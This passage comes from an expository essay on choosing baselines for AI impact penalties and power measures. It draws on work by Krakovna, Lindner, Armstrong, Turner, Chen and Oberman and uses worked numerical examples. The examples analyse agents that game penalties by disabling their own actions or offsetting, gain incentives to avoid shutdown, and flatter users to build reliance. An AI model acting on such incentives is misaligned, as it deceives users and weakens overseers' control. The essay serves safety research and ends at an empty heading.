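In the comments on Krakovna's post, a reader asked whether the baseline should reflect what ought to happen, since the default here is that somebody dies. Krakovna replied that the baseline only describes what happens by default, to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. That is a good reason not to penalize an agent for a death it had no part in, but the stepwise baseline also filters out the death in this case, even though the agent set the car moving.

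Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, identify a related fault in the rollouts. A rollout assumes that the agent takes one action and then does nothing, so it leaves out whatever a jumping robot would do to land safely. They suggest predicting what the agent would do next under its current policy. The driving agent would then receive no penalty for accelerating if its policy was to brake at the light. But if the agent could change its policy on the way, it would do best to accelerate with a plan to brake, then drop the plan and run the light, since running it still carries no penalty once the agent gets there.

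### Opening a door and rescuing a vase

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* illustrates the same problem with a robot that opens the front door to go out for groceries. If the robot leaves the door open, wind will blow in and knock over a vase. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door behind it.

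Braking and closing the door are both cases of offsetting, which was the fault in the experiment with the vase on the belt. Krakovna explains the difference by the purpose of each effect. The robot opens the door only to get to the shop, and nobody wants the resulting draught, so it should close the door. In the vase experiment, keeping the vase off the belt is the goal of the task, so the agent should leave the vase where it is. Neither inaction baseline captures this distinction, because it depends on the purpose of the task.

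### Rewarding the finished state or restarting the baseline

The first of Krakovna's two proposals keeps the initial inaction baseline, allows all offsetting, and changes the task reward so that the agent earns some reward in every state where the task is still done. She argues that this is fair to ask of designers, because they can be expected to specify what the agent should achieve, even though they can't list everything it should leave alone.

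In the earlier vase calculation, the agent rescued the vase with 18 steps left and lost 2 for each step on which the world differed from the baseline. Suppose it now earns 3 for each step the vase is off the belt, instead of 50 for taking it off. If it leaves the vase in safety, it gets 18 × (3 − 2) = 18. If it puts the vase back after three steps, it gets only 3 × (3 − 2) = 3, so it keeps the vase off the belt. This works only if the reward per step is larger than the penalty. With a reward of 1, the agent would lose 1 on every step after the rescue, so it would do better not to rescue the vase.

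Her second proposal is for designers who can't write such a reward. It keeps inaction as the baseline but restarts it whenever the agent receives a task reward. When the agent receives 50 for rescuing the vase, the new baseline begins with the vase off the belt, where it would stay if the agent did nothing more. Suppose the rescue incurs a single penalty of 2. The agent then keeps 48 if it leaves the vase alone. If it puts the vase back after three steps, it differs from the new baseline for 15 steps, loses 2 for each, and ends up with 48 − 30 = 18.

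Krakovna stressed in the comments that the baseline keeps moving after a restart. If it stayed fixed at the moment of the reward, the agent would have a reason to stop anyone who later picked up the vase, just as an agent with a starting-state baseline takes the sushi. She also noted that the method still needs rollouts when the baseline restarts and when the episode ends, so that the agent is penalized for harms that haven't happened yet.

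| Method | Closes the front door? | Leaves the rescued vase in safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | No | Yes |
| Initial inaction with a single reward | Yes | No |
| Initial inaction with a reward in every finished state | Yes | Yes, if the reward outweighs the penalty |
| Inaction that restarts at each reward | Yes, if no reward comes before the robot has closed it | Yes |

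The condition on the front door in the last row matters because designers often give small rewards for progress to make learning easier. If the robot earned a point for stepping outside, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the robot would again have no reason to close it. Krakovna therefore assumes the agent receives rewards rarely, and only for the task itself.

Initial inaction also makes training harder. Many learning methods assume the *Markov property*, which means that a reward depends only on the agent's current situation and not on how it got there. Stepwise inaction has this property if the agent knows the previous state, but initial inaction doesn't, because what the world would be like without the agent's actions depends on how long the agent has been running. Krakovna suggests comparing the agent's current state with a single state drawn at random from the initial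 inaction rollout, or applying one penalty at the start for the difference between what the agent's policy will do and what inaction would do. The second option requires a model of everything the agent might do, while an inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens when it does nothing.

### Three objections

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding every finished state. One is that a finished state can have side effects of its own. Suppose the agent can rescue the vase only by knocking a lamp off the shelf, and the broken lamp adds 4 to the penalty on every step. With a reward of 3, the agent leaves both objects alone, because it would lose 3 on every step (3 − 2 − 4). With a reward of 10, it gains 4 on every step and breaks the lamp. So a designer who sets the reward high to make sure the agent keeps the vase safe may also get a broken lamp. This objection applies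 to any impact penalty, since a large enough single reward would also lead the agent to break the lamp. But a reward on every step makes it harder to see how much damage the total reward will outweigh.

They also point out that many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that runs a chemical plant, for example, might earn a reward for as long as the plant produces something. Restarting the baseline doesn't help here either, because if the agent earns a reward on every step, the baseline restarts on every step and becomes stepwise inaction again.

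The remaining objection is that the agent gains a reason to avoid being shut down, because it keeps receiving reward after the task is done. In the vase example, it receives a net reward of 1 on every step after the rescue, so it would lose 10 if somebody switched it off ten steps early. An agent given a single reward of 50 would have no further reward to lose. This seems the most serious of the three objections, since limiting an agent's impact is partly a way of keeping it under control.

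Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was "still an unsolved problem" and that the field needed a new baseline. They sketched one that uses a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would have to leave alone whatever the goal state causes, but could undo anything else. The rescue causes the vase to be whole, so the agent couldn't put it back on the belt. Reaching the shop doesn't cause the front door to be open, so the robot could close it. They note that this works only for tasks with a definite goal state. It also requires somebody to draw the graph, and it seems to prevent the agent from undoing the bad consequences of success as well as the good ones. If rescuing the vase left water on the floor, the agent would have to leave the water there.

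### Preparing for a second task

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* proposes rewarding an agent for staying able to do a second task, because people may want something else done in the same place later. An agent that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Since nobody knows what the second task will be, the method picks that task's goal state at random, with every state equally likely.

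By itself, this reward would make the agent take the sushi from the conveyor belt, because some of the possible tasks involve sushi. To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that follows the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode. When the second task begins, both agents head for its goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, and chance plays no part, the reward for that task is

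γ^max(n, n′).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the second task is to put flowers in a vase that the reference agent could reach in 5 steps. The real agent's reward is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 if it is 5 or fewer steps away, so it gains nothing by being closer than the reference agent. The reward falls to 0.43 if the real agent is 8 steps away, and to 0 if it has broken the vase. For a task that involves the sushi, the reward is 0 whatever the real agent does, because the human has already eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world. In worlds without chance events, these rewards create the same incentives as relative reachability.

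The paper runs the baseline from the start because of cases like the open door. The reference agent stays at home and the vase stays whole, so the real agent keeps losing reward if it lets the wind break the vase. But running the baseline from the start also rewards an agent for putting a rescued vase back on the belt. The paper accepts this and, like Krakovna's post, relies on the task reward to keep the agent from doing so.

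In the experiments, an agent using the exact version of the method always took the sushi without the baseline and never took it with the baseline. The exact version also avoided every side effect in the worlds where it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the rewards could handle that puzzle, and caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. Adding the baseline reduced how often the neural network agent interfered with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. But none of these worlds contained a harm that the agent could set in motion and then stop, so the argument for starting the baseline at the beginning rests on the door example, not on an experiment.

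Chance is also a problem for the method. Suppose that one time in ten, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person when this happens, or break the vase itself when it doesn't. To get both right, the reference agent has to face the same chance events as the real one. A simulation can do this by reusing the same random numbers, but the paper says it is unclear how to do it outside a simulation.

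### A robot that blocks its own way

Stuart Armstrong found a different fault, which changing the baseline doesn't fix. In his series of posts *Subagents and impact measures*, he argued that impact penalties can make an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning that its preferences conflict with those of its future self. People who put their alarm clock across the room have this conflict, because they want to get up but expect to want to stay in bed. Armstrong's agent also restricts its future self, but for a stranger reason.

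Suppose a robot earns 10 the first time it stands on a blue button 8 squares to its east. The penalty is attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, standing on a red button, which is worth 5. The red button is 3 squares south of the midpoint of the robot's path. The penalty depends on how easily the robot could reach the red button, even though going there isn't part of its task. At a discount of 0.9 per step, the auxiliary goal is worth 5 × 0.9ⁿ when the robot is n steps away. The robot starts 7 steps from the red button, comes within 3 as it passes, and ends up 7 away again. If we add up the sizes of the changes in value along the way, as Armstrong does, the penalty is 2 × 5 × (0.9³ − 0.9⁷) = 2.51.

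The robot could also take a 46-step detour, which never brings it within 7 steps of the red button but takes it as far as 30 steps away. Or, before setting off, it could disable its ability to move south for the next 12 turns. It would then need 15 turns to reach the red button, 12 to wait and 3 to move south. Disabling itself incurs a penalty of 5 × (0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵) = 1.36. After that, walking east incurs no penalty, because it doesn't change how soon the robot could reach the red button.

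| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the blue button | 4.30 | 2.51 | 1.80 |
| Take the detour | 0.08 | 4.36 | −4.28 |
| Disable moving south, then walk straight | 4.30 | 1.36 | 2.94 |

The robot does best by disabling a move it was never going to make. It walks the same squares and presses the same button as in the first plan, so its effect on the world is the same, but its penalty is almost half as large. Locking its wheels would be worthwhile even with a deduction of up to 1.14. In Armstrong's version, the robot blocks itself for more than 30 turns. That helps here too (a 40-turn block gives a total of 1.97), but it wouldn't at a discount of 0.99. The 12-turn block beats walking straight at any discount below 1.

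Armstrong worked this out for stepwise inaction and then extended it to the other two baselines. Under both, the comparison robot stays where it started, 7 steps from the red button. The real robot incurs a penalty on every turn it is closer than that, so it gains by making sure it can't reach the button in fewer than 7 turns.

The fault could have come from the stepwise baseline, which resets on every turn, or from the optimization in the penalty, since attainable utility is the most reward the agent could collect if it tried. A follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020), traced the fault to the optimization. What an agent could achieve depends on which actions it can take, so it can change the penalty by giving up an action, without changing anything else in the world. A penalty for the number of dirty plates doesn't have this problem, even with a baseline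 that resets on every turn, because that number doesn't depend on what the robot is able to do.

Armstrong added that we could also describe the disabled robot as having all its moves but being in a state where trying to go south does nothing. The penalty then depends only on states, so the robot is formally consistent, but it still disables itself. "Time-inconsistent" may therefore not be the best name for the problem, which is that an agent can lower its penalty without lowering its impact. If Armstrong's diagnosis is right, relative reachability and the future-tasks method are exposed to the same problem, because both depend on how quickly the agent could reach a state if it tried.

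### Later work

Nobody seems to have found a baseline that handles the red light, the door and the rescued vase correctly without help from the task reward. Some later work changes the penalty instead. *Low impact agency* describes a 2022 proposal by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that bases the penalty only on changes in the agent's distance from the baseline. With initial inaction, and ignoring discounting, a robot that loses 2 for opening the door gets 2 back for closing it. The driving agent would lose 30 for hitting the pedestrian and nothing for braking, so it would stop. But an agent that loses 2 for rescuing the vase would also get 2 back for returning it to the belt, so it would end up with 50 for letting the vase break and 48 for keeping it safe.

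Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, ask what problem impact penalties are meant to solve. They treat the task reward as a rough guess at what the designer wants, and assume that the agent will learn the true goal later. They prove that, until then, the agent should balance the reward it expects against its ability to pursue the goals it might turn out to have. One form of their solution includes a default policy that starts at the beginning of the episode, but any such policy subtracts the same amount from every option, so the agent's best choice doesn't depend on the baseline. However, such an agent has an incentive to keep its options open, which again gives it a reason to take the sushi. They warn that it may also prevent people from correcting it.

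Turner and colleagues also tested the attainable utility penalty with the stepwise baseline, by giving agents a new goal after ten steps. In a world with a box to push, the agent with the penalty did better than one without it on 78 percent of 1,000 random goals. In a world with a person pacing back and forth, it did better on only 49 percent. They weren't sure why, and wrote that choosing a baseline "remains more of an art than a science".

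*Low impact agency* still treated the baseline as an open problem in 2023. It suggested avoiding the dispute over definitions by training a model on people's ratings of how much impact an action has. This might work well for familiar actions, but someone rating the impact of braking at a red light still has to compare it with something, and different raters may choose different baselines without saying so.

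Other papers have kept the stepwise baseline, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), partly because it penalizes each action only once. For the same reason, braking does not reduce the penalty the driving agent has already received.

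## Is doing nothing the right default for an AI system?

Doing nothing is usually harmless for a cleaning robot, but a car that does nothing on a winding road will crash at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues point out that in that case the stepwise inaction baseline fails to penalize smaller harms. If the agent spills coffee in the car while steering, it receives no penalty, because doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled the coffee anyway.

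Suppose the car is worth 100 and the coffee 1. The table gives the penalty just after the bend under two baselines, one in which the agent does nothing and one in which it follows the road.

| What the agent does | Doing nothing, counting only losses | Doing nothing, counting all changes | Following the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers carefully | 0 | 101 | 0 |
| Steers and spills the coffee | 0 | 100 | 1 |
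| Does nothing and crashes | 0 | 0 | 101 |

If the penalty counts only losses, nothing the agent does at the bend adds to it. If it counts all changes, careful driving gets the highest penalty, because spilling the coffee makes the world slightly more like the wreck in the baseline. Inaction rollouts don't help, since they assume the agent does nothing after this bend, so the car crashes at the next one.

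A baseline that never penalizes inaction suits a cleaning robot, but with that baseline, an agent driving a car has no reason to steer except the task reward.

Starting the baseline earlier helps if the journey began in a garage, where a car that does nothing is safe. But as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving, and then the initial inaction baseline also includes a crash. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) warns that when inaction leads to a bad outcome, an agent may avoid its task or cause the bad outcome after finishing it. In the worst case, the agent would drive its passengers home, collect the reward and then crash the car.

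Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but concede that it is hard to define such a default without reference to the task. A driver with a flat tyre should leave the road, and the default doesn't apply to an agent that runs a chemical plant. Impact penalties spared designers from listing everything the agent should leave alone, but now designers would have to write a new default for every kind of job. Lindner and colleagues say that experts could sometimes do this, but it takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider it an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties in tasks that need continuous control.

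### When every action changes everything

Inaction can be a poor default even where it is safe. The weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that a robot crossing a yard may change which days it rains next month. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such chaotic environments, almost any action leads to a world very different from the one that follows inaction, so penalizing that difference pushes the agent to do nothing.

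Lowering the weight on the penalty doesn't solve this. Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel, any movement changes the later weather by 1,000, and breaking a window changes the world by another 5. The robot will make the delivery only if the weight is below 0.01, because above that the penalty for changing the weather exceeds the reward. But at such a low weight, breaking the window adds less than 0.05 to the penalty, so the robot will break it to save a little time. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can then go from doing nothing to doing damage, with no useful setting in between.

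The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. An agent that can't forecast next month's weather will predict the same weather whether or not it moves, but one with a powerful physics engine may foresee how its movement changes the weather. Weakening the agent's forecasts would also make it less able to foresee the broken window. Describing the world in broader terms removes some irrelevant detail, but the description could still include whether it rains over a whole city.

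A more promising remedy is to compare probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. The chance of rain on 1 June may be 30 percent whether or not the robot moves, so the difference is 0, while moving raises the chance of a broken window from perhaps 1 percent to 100. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had turned this idea into a working penalty for chaotic environments. Comparing probabilities also wouldn't help on the winding road, where a car that does nothing is almost certain to crash.

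There is little experimental evidence on this. In *SafeLife 1.0*, agents with heavy penalties tended to do nothing and never finished their tasks. In levels with random changes, the penalty grew large soon after each episode began and outweighed the reward. But these penalties used a starting-state baseline, so the results don't show how an inaction baseline would perform.

### What people expected the agent to do

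In an online discussion with Krakovna, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked which baseline fits what people mean when they say someone had an impact on them. He suggested comparing what the agent did with what the affected people expected it to do. In simple cases, this gives the same answer as stepwise inaction. We don't expect a particular stranger to steal our wallet, so if he does, he has an impact on us by either test.

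Shah pointed out that, on a busy road, stepwise inaction compares the world with one in which all the other drivers fall unconscious, causing crashes and a huge traffic jam. By that standard, they have an enormous impact on you just by continuing to drive. Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline was probably not the final answer, and suggested comparing the world with one in which the other drivers never left their garages. Shah replied that the roads would then always be empty, so the other drivers would constantly affect you by keeping you from driving at 120 miles per hour. It is also unclear when this baseline should begin for a person, because people have no equivalent of the start of a training episode.

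Suppose your commute takes 30 minutes in normal traffic, 15 on empty roads and 180 if everyone else passes out.

| What happens | Your journey | Compared with unconscious drivers | Compared with empty roads | Compared with what you expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone drives normally | 30 minutes | 150 minutes faster | 15 minutes slower | No difference |
| One driver passes out and causes a crash | 60 minutes | 120 minutes faster | 45 minutes slower | 30 minutes slower |

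The last column fits ordinary speech best. It also gives the right result for the coffee, since passengers expect the car to follow the road and their coffee to stay in the cup.

Krakovna objected that this baseline is a counterfactual too, and that it requires a lot of subjective information from people. Someone may not even have a single expectation. You can be surprised by a friend's behaviour while part of you thinks you should have seen it coming. Shah accepted that he had no clear way to put his baseline into code. He was trying to explain what people find impactful, and thought there might be no natural baseline.

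His proposal would have the same faults as Baldwin's expectation baseline if it were used to set a penalty. If a robot breaks a glass every evening, its owner soon expects it to, and the penalty no longer counts the breakages. An agent could also reduce its penalty by lowering expectations, for instance by warning the owner each morning that it may damage the kitchen. If the penalty counted all changes, the agent would lose reward for putting out a fire that nobody expected it to notice. People also have few expectations about agents that do unfamiliar work, which is where designers most need a general penalty. These problems don't refute Shah's account of how people use the word "impact", but they do suggest that penalizing surprise is a poor way to prevent damage.

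### Should the default be good?

In the comments on the post Krakovna wrote as Vika, Adam Shimi asked whether a baseline should reflect what ought to happen. He proposed that an impact measure should put a value on the baseline. The agent should lose reward for changing a good default outcome and should act differently when the default outcome is bad.

Krakovna wanted the baseline to describe only what happens by default. She replied that specifying what should happen usually takes human input specific to each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. She compared doing nothing with never having been deployed. If someone dies before the agent is deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact. She also thought Shimi's intuition came partly from the phrase "killing someone by not doing something", because "killing" already implies responsibility.

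Her comparison works for an agent in a box but not for one that is driving. If nobody had deployed the driving agent, a person would probably be steering the car along the road. If the agent does nothing now, nobody is steering. Never having been deployed is therefore a much safer default than stopping mid-task.

Alex Turner, who helped introduce the stepwise baseline, asked Shimi how anyone would know what should happen. Shimi suggested comparing both possible outcomes with the present. A pedestrian's death is a bigger change from the present than a car braking, so the agent should brake. Turner liked this baseline but said it gives an agent a strong reason to avoid being shut down, because losing the ability to pursue any goal would count as a very large change.

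Turner then suggested in a comment that a "dumber" policy could be trained to stand in for inaction at each step. It would represent what normally happens, and the agent would try to improve on it. A simple driving policy that keeps to its lane and brakes for obstacles would avoid the crash, so the spilled coffee would count. Turner reported no test of this idea.

The simpler policy's baseline would depend on its training. If it learned from drivers who do 35 in a 30 zone, an agent would not be penalized for doing 35 and might be penalized for keeping to the limit. Leaving out the drivers who speed would fix that, but whoever selected the drivers would then be deciding how people ought to drive.

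### Can experts choose a neutral default?

Lindner and colleagues say the baseline should represent a safe policy, under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. Experts know a great deal about what is likely to cause harm, but they also have to decide which harms matter more.

Suppose engineers are choosing what a car should do by default when its agent stops responding. Per million uses, stopping in its lane will kill 2 passengers and 5 people in other cars, while pulling over will kill 6 passengers and 2 other people. Engineers can estimate these numbers using their expertise, but the choice also depends on how they weigh the deaths. An engineer who counts every death equally will choose to stop in the lane, since 7 deaths are fewer than 8. One who thinks that passengers should bear the risks of their own car will choose to pull over.

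Experts who choose a default policy therefore still make some value judgements, but far fewer than a complete account of what people value would require. Hardly anyone disputes that following the road is better than crashing. Once they have chosen a policy, what would happen under it is a factual question, just as a judge can look up a patient's right to free medicine without deciding whether the law is fair. Using inaction as the default avoids ranking outcomes, but on a winding road that means treating a crash as neutral.

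### A default fixed by contract

If someone has to choose the default, it matters who chooses and when. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes insuring an AI agent one action at a time. The system charges a toll for the risk before the agent does anything with outside consequences, such as sending an email or making a payment.

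The toll compares the action with a safe default, which is the action that commits the operator to least while keeping the same intention. Instead of sending an email, the agent saves a draft. Instead of paying an invoice, it prepares the payment for approval. The contract lists these defaults in advance, so the operator can't choose one after seeing the toll. For an action a with default a⁰, the toll is

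c(a) = ρ(loss after a) − ρ(loss after a⁰),

where ρ is a measure of risk and the agent behaves in the same way afterwards in both cases.

Suppose ρ is the average loss, and an agent is about to pay a $10,000 invoice that has a 2 percent chance of being fraudulent. Paying it has an average loss of $200. Waiting for approval has an average loss of $20 from late fees, so if waiting is the default, the toll for paying is $180. An operator who could pick the default afterwards might choose "pay without checking the bank details", which has an average loss of $400. The toll would then be −$200, and Chen's scheme would charge nothing, as it does for any negative toll.

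Each agent also has a budget for tolls. With $500, it can make two such payments and has $140 left. The system will then block a third payment, replace it with the default or ask a person. Chen proves that if the system's toll estimates are high enough with a chosen probability, the tolls on completed actions will stay within the budget with that same probability. He also proves that if the contract groups related actions and the system can track their combined risk, splitting a large payment into ten small ones doesn't change the total toll. An operator can still spread the payments over several companies, unless the contract groups those too.

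The scheme assumes that someone can estimate the losses that would have followed an action the agent didn't take, using a simulator, a causal model or past records. Chen doesn't claim that tolls lead to better outcomes, since an agent might refuse to act. The paper is theoretical and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

Fixing the default in advance stops the operator from manipulating it, but the default can still be harmful. Suppose an agent that manages a block of flats is about to email the tenants about a gas leak. The default, saving a draft, would lead to an average loss of $50,000, so the agent should pay nothing for sending the email. But if it carelessly attaches the tenants' bank details, causing a loss of $2,000, the toll is still negative and the agent still pays nothing. The larger loss from saving a draft masks the loss from the disclosure, just as the crash masked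 the spilled coffee. To avoid this, the contract would need a better default for emergencies, such as sending a standard warning.

### Deferring to a human

The default could also be to let a person decide. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can hand each decision to a human. Its baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. In the car example, a human would be driving and would normally follow the road.

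This proposal assumes that the human is available and competent at every step. A person who hasn't looked at the road for ten minutes may do little better than no driver at all in the first few seconds after taking over. Marklund and colleagues only report the proposal. Their own baseline, a world without the agent, doesn't require a human to be ready to take over.

They also consider an agent that acts at random, which researchers often use as the zero point when scoring game-playing systems. This agent would do almost no damage in the building game Minecraft, but they point out that random actions could be disastrous elsewhere. They object to another proposal, which lets researchers choose any reference policy, because an agent can do worse than an excellent policy without doing any harm.

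Falling below a baseline doesn't show how bad an outcome is, so Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point. This "orthogonal value" is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a Minecraft world filled with random blocks. They call a performance V *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

In their gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has wiped out half of the difference and is 0.5-catastrophic. The definition makes sense only if the baseline, the value of the world without the agent, is higher than the orthogonal value, which they expect in realistic cases. They calculate the values for the gridworld and argue informally about Minecraft, but they don't test any agents.

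### An average of possible actions

*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) compares each action with an average over all the actions the agent could take first, instead of giving one action a special status. A *reference distribution* sets how much each action counts in that average. For example, if steering round a bend is worth 100, swerving 40 and doing nothing 0, the baseline is a weighted average of those three values.

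| Action | Value | Compared with an equal average (46.7) | Compared with an average that gives steering 80 percent and the others 10 percent each (84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | 100 | +53.3 | +16 |
| Swerve | 40 | −6.7 | −44 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −46.7 | −84 |

Changing the reference distribution changes every action's figure by the same amount, so the baseline we subtract doesn't affect how the actions rank in a single choice.

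The choice of baseline matters for impact penalties because they discard information after subtracting the baseline. A penalty that counts all changes ignores whether each is an increase or a decrease. With the equal average as the baseline, swerving then has the smallest penalty (6.7), while with the other average, steering does (16). A penalty that counts only losses treats everything above the baseline alike, so its results also depend on the baseline.

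The method assumes that the agent behaves the same way after each first action. As tested, it also needs a simulator that can return to the same state and try every action with the same random events. Anything that happens regardless of the action then cancels out, including random noise, but chaotic changes that the agent sets off do not.

Chen and colleagues tested it on four simulated bodies, adding 64 dimensions of irrelevant noise to the model's observations. The model had to pick the best first action for goals it hadn't seen in training. It was right 99.98 percent of the time for a pole balanced on a cart, 96 percent for a reaching arm, 64 percent for a running cheetah and 31 percent for a walker. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. A model of similar size that predicted the whole future scored between 25 and 30 percent on all four, so the advantage on the walker was slight.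 The tests all used an equal average, and none measured side effects.

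## What default is used to measure an AI system's power over people?

An AI system that can only give advice changes nothing until someone acts on the advice, so to measure its power we have to know how people would have acted without it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI adviser with probability ε in each round and otherwise acts as she would have anyway. Using the adviser can make her rely on it more, so ε changes from one round to the next:

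εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ).

Here η is how strongly the adviser's latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Growth slows as ε approaches 1, because less of the person's behaviour is left for the adviser to influence. Oberman's example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows the route turn by turn and couldn't find it alone.

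### What the adviser could do and what the person can guarantee

Oberman measures the adviser's power as the largest departure from the person's unaided course that it could cause. Suppose Nadia always drives to work over a bridge, and her navigation app could send her through a tunnel instead. If ε is 0.35, the app can raise the chance that she takes the tunnel from 0 to 0.35, so its power over one trip is 0.35. Oberman says this is Dahl's definition of power, with the unaided course as the "otherwise". But Dahl's M compares one act with its absence, so by that measure an app that recommends the bridge has no power over her. Oberman's figure is 0.35 whatever the app recommends, because it depends on what the app could do.

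He measures the person's power as the value she can guarantee by her own choices, whatever the adviser says. Suppose the bridge always gets Nadia to work on time, which is worth 1 to her, and the tunnel always makes her late, which is worth 0. In the worst case, the app recommends the tunnel every day. She then arrives on time only when she ignores it, so the value she can guarantee is 1 − ε.

Suppose she starts by ignoring the app, η is 0.2 and δ is 0.05.

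| Round | ε, the app's power over one trip | What Nadia can guarantee per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

If the app keeps building reliance this strongly, ε levels off at 0.8. If it stops, ε falls by 5 percent a round.

The two measures add up to 1 here because the bridge is both Nadia's usual route and the best she could do alone. But Oberman uses her habits as the baseline for the app's power, and the best she could do alone as the baseline for Nadia's power. If she usually took a slow road although she knew about the bridge, an app that sent her over the bridge would move her away from her habit and towards the best she could do alone.

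Nadia's guarantee falls even if the app always recommends the bridge and she is never late. Oberman therefore defines an index of disempowerment, which is what she could have got at the start with no adviser minus what she can get given the adviser's actual advice. In round 5, the index is 0.61 per trip for an app that keeps recommending the tunnel and 0 for one that keeps recommending the bridge. He keeps the guarantee as well, because the person with the good app couldn't resist if the good advice stopped. This follows the republican idea of freedom, on which someone at another's mercy is unfree even if the other treats her well.

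It is debatable whether Nadia really couldn't resist. The guarantee is calculated with ε held at its current level, and in Oberman's model reliance never depends on how good the advice is. A real driver who was late three days running would probably stop listening. So the guarantee is probably too pessimistic about mistakes that people notice quickly, and more realistic about advice whose faults take years to show, such as pension advice.

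The model also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans. If the adviser recommends the tunnel, Nadia might infer that there is traffic on the bridge and take a third road. Oberman proves that a person's guarantee never rises as ε grows, provided her own choices ignore the messages and the adviser can recommend anything she could do herself. He leaves open whether this holds for someone who draws her own conclusions from the advice.

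### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

An AI adviser can have an incentive to make users rely on it even if nobody wants it to. Oberman supposes that training rewards the adviser for users' approval, and that users who rely on it more give it higher ratings. In each round, the adviser can send either the most helpful answer or a flattering, slightly less useful message that builds reliance.

In his numerical example, the flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round and moves ε 1 percent of the way from its current value to 1. Approval in every later round then rises by the same amount as ε. Each round's approval counts 5 percent less than the previous round's, and ε returns to 0 at the end of each session.

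Flattery in the first round of a fifteen-round session raises approval by 0.01 in each of the fourteen rounds that follow. With discounting, this is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097,

which is less than the 0.1 it costs. A sixteenth round brings the gain to 0.102. The best strategy for the adviser is therefore never to flatter in a fifteen-round session, and to flatter in a sixteen-round one.

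The change at sixteen rounds is sharp but small. With these numbers, the adviser does best to send one flattering message, in the first round, which brings ε to only 0.01. With a second, it would gain about 0.096 but still lose 0.1. If the relationship never ends, the adviser does best to flatter for 64 rounds, until Nadia follows the app 47 percent of the time. If the discount is 1 percent a round instead of 5, it does best to flatter until she follows the app about 90 percent of the time.

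This matters for safety checks, which also need a baseline. Suppose a regulator requires that no message shift a person's behaviour by more than the current ε. Oberman shows that every message automatically passes, since a message can only affect the share of behaviour that follows it. An adviser with an ε of 0.47 passes as easily as one with an ε of 0. A fixed limit on ε, enforced from outside, limits how much of their guarantee a person can lose, and short sessions remove the reason to flatter. But neither measure reverses the effects the adviser has already had, for example if it has persuaded Nadia to sell her house.

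### Which Nadia is the baseline?

Oberman raises an objection to his own baseline, which is fixed at what the person would have done without advice when she first got the adviser. At that point, we can in principle observe the baseline by watching what she does without advice. But unaided skill fades with disuse, so a year later, watching her act without advice would no longer show us that baseline.

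Suppose Nadia could find 90 of 100 addresses in her city on her own when she got the app. Now she could find only 50 without it, and she follows it on 60 percent of her trips. If the app always sent her to the wrong place, she would find 40 percent of 50, or 20. If she had never got the app, she could now find 80 rather than 90, because the city has changed some of its roads.

| Baseline | Addresses found unaided | What she can guarantee now | Loss |
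|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia at the start, assuming her skill hasn't faded | 90 | 36 | 54 |
| Nadia at the start, allowing for faded skill | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| Nadia now, without the app | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Nadia now, if she had never had the app | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The first row follows Oberman's model, which leaves out the fading of her skill and so understates the loss. Deleting the app would bring ε to 0 but would not restore that skill. She could then guarantee 50, a loss of 40 measured from where she started but no loss measured from what she can do now.

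Measuring her loss from what she can do now makes the app seem more harmless the more skill she loses. If she could find only 10 addresses unaided, she could guarantee 4. Her loss would be 86 compared with the start but only 6 compared with the present. Baldwin's expectation baseline has the same fault, because it eventually shifts to whatever people have grown used to.

The starting baseline is also flawed, because with it we would count the effect of the new roads as the app's. The figure of 80 best measures what the app has done to Nadia, but it is also the hardest to find, since we would need to compare her with similar drivers who never had the app. The figure of 50 is still useful to anyone deciding whether to switch the app off tomorrow. Oberman keeps the baseline fixed in his results and leaves its drift to future work.

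### A bystander and a random assistant

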